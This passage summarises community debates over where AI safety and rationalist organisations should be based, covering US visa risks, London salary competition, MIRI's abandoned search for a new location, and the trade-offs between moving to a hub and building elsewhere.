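A hub's staff can also be more international than its location suggests. By Vaniver's count, only two of the six people on LessWrong's core team were American in 2020, and the other four had come on visas. But people who emigrate don't speak for the countries they left. The underrepresentation is well documented, but the claim that it leads to worse safety research, though plausible, is untested.

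### Depending on American visas

Nearly half of the technical field's staff work for organisations based in the Bay Area, so a US presidential proclamation can suddenly disrupt those organisations' hiring, as the $100,000 H-1B fee did. Vaniver wondered whether it would have been easier to bring in promising people from around the world if the field had developed around Oxford.

London is the field's insurance, at least for labs with offices in both countries, though Britain is tightening its own rules on settlement.

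Vaniver's advice, as another commenter summarised it, was that people who expect their country's politics to get much worse should not try to time their departure. Someone who thinks the country will fall apart within ten years should leave now rather than plan to leave just before the ten years are up. mingyuan thought widespread violence very unlikely and saw no reason to flee. Visa rules are a more immediate worry, but the evidence that they cause harm is mostly anecdotal.

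### London's start-ups

Constantin reports that the American labs expanding in London are bidding up pay for people whom British start-ups also need. A start-up with enough money for 18 months can't easily match Anthropic's offers, which include shares that employees can now sell on a stock exchange.

Higher pay benefits engineers. A city with more employers also attracts more engineers, and some who join the labs will leave to found companies, as Mistral's founders did in Paris. But start-ups have to pay the higher salaries this year, and the new founders may not appear for five years.

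Safety charities in London are in the same position, and so is the AI Security Institute, which has to work within government pay scales. Charities can't offer their staff a large payout if the organisation succeeds. It will be hard to tell how much of this pressure comes from the labs' arrival, because demand for AI engineers has risen almost everywhere.

### MIRI looks for somewhere else

MIRI spent many months considering whether to leave the Bay Area. In 2020, after the pandemic had scattered its staff, one employee wrote in a comment on *The rationalist community's location problem* that MIRI was very seriously considering moving to another country, most likely Canada, or to another part of the US. At one point the main options were the Toronto area and rural New Hampshire. By 2021 the favourites were Bellingham, a small city in Washington state near the Canadian border, and Peekskill,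 about an hour by train from New York.

mingyuan worked for MIRI but disagreed with the plan. Going through all the rationalists they knew, mingyuan and some housemates could think of only five who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire. If the institute went and the others stayed, it would lose the contacts and recruits it got from the community, and the community might fall apart.

In *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion*, somebody from Open Philanthropy, writing in a personal capacity, felt "pretty bad" about MIRI's two favoured locations, saying both were too far from a big city to hire good people, especially anyone whose partner also needed a job. Others pointed out that an hour's journey to Grand Central station means about two hours to one's final destination. One person who expected to move with MIRI estimated a 40% chance of giving up after the first or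 second dark winter near Seattle.

MIRI decided to stay. The board member who ran the search said this was mainly because MIRI had become less sure of its strategy and didn't want to make an expensive move based on a guess about what the organisation would be like in two or five years. The sites had also become less appealing, because Bellingham seemed too isolated and too dark in winter, and the area around Peekskill has some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country. MIRI planned to put less emphasis on its Berkeley office for the next year and expected some staff to live elsewhere.

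MIRI dropped the plan before trying to create a hub, mainly because of doubts about its own strategy. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a new hub would have failed, though Jones takes it as a sign of how hard it is to create one, since MIRI had a better chance than most. It is better evidence of how much time a group can spend looking for a town that everybody would accept.

### Move to a hub, or build elsewhere?

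Jones argues for moving to London or San Francisco because ambitious people go there expecting to find other ambitious people. Effective altruists recruit from the same group of driven graduates, so they can't easily choose a different city on their own. He makes an exception for work that depends little on the wider world, as MIRI's did, and he thought the animal rights organisations gathering in Berlin were a promising example.

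On the thread about jobs outside the hubs, one commenter was puzzled by people who believed that AI would decide humanity's future but wouldn't move for it. Somebody replied that the same argument applies to employers, who should be more willing to hire people who can't relocate if the problem is that important.

How much an employer would lose through remote work depends on the task. A member of the LessWrong team, which then had three people, guessed that working remotely would reduce the team's performance by 30% to 40% if it only built features, as an established technology company does. But the team also spent a lot of time working out what to do, and the member thought being in one room mattered far more for that. This distinction fits the research on remote teams, which tend to be better at carrying out ideas than at coming up with them.

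The case for building elsewhere is partly about culture. A commenter on *Say nay to the Bay as the default*, which argues for the American East Coast, thought that many complaints about effective altruism were really complaints about Silicon Valley, and that the movement would absorb less of its culture if it were less centred there. Another commenter distinguished the claim that the hub should be on the East Coast from the claim that people starting something new should do it there, which doesn't require anyone to move.

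Vaniver thought concentration helped the community do its work, while dispersion helped it recruit. Ideally, he thought, every organisation would be in one place, but there would also be a healthy group near every major university, and the organisations would publish enough for those groups to keep up. He suspected that Boston and Seattle would have stronger communities if so many of their members hadn't moved to Berkeley. Habryka thought that without Berkeley there would hardly be a community at all. Neither view can be tested, because no one can observe how the community would have developed without Berkeley.

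Secondary hubs might make the choice less stark. To Vaniver, 80,000 Hours seemed to be doing well after leaving the Bay Area, though it had moved to another hub. He thought other organisations could follow one at a time if conditions in the Bay got worse.

Most of the people in these debates already lived in a hub or could easily move to one. mingyuan apologised for focusing on America and explained that "so many of us are already here". Vaniver also had the impression that most of the good people were in the US or could get there, but he said he didn't know how far to trust it, because most of the people he could judge had already arrived.
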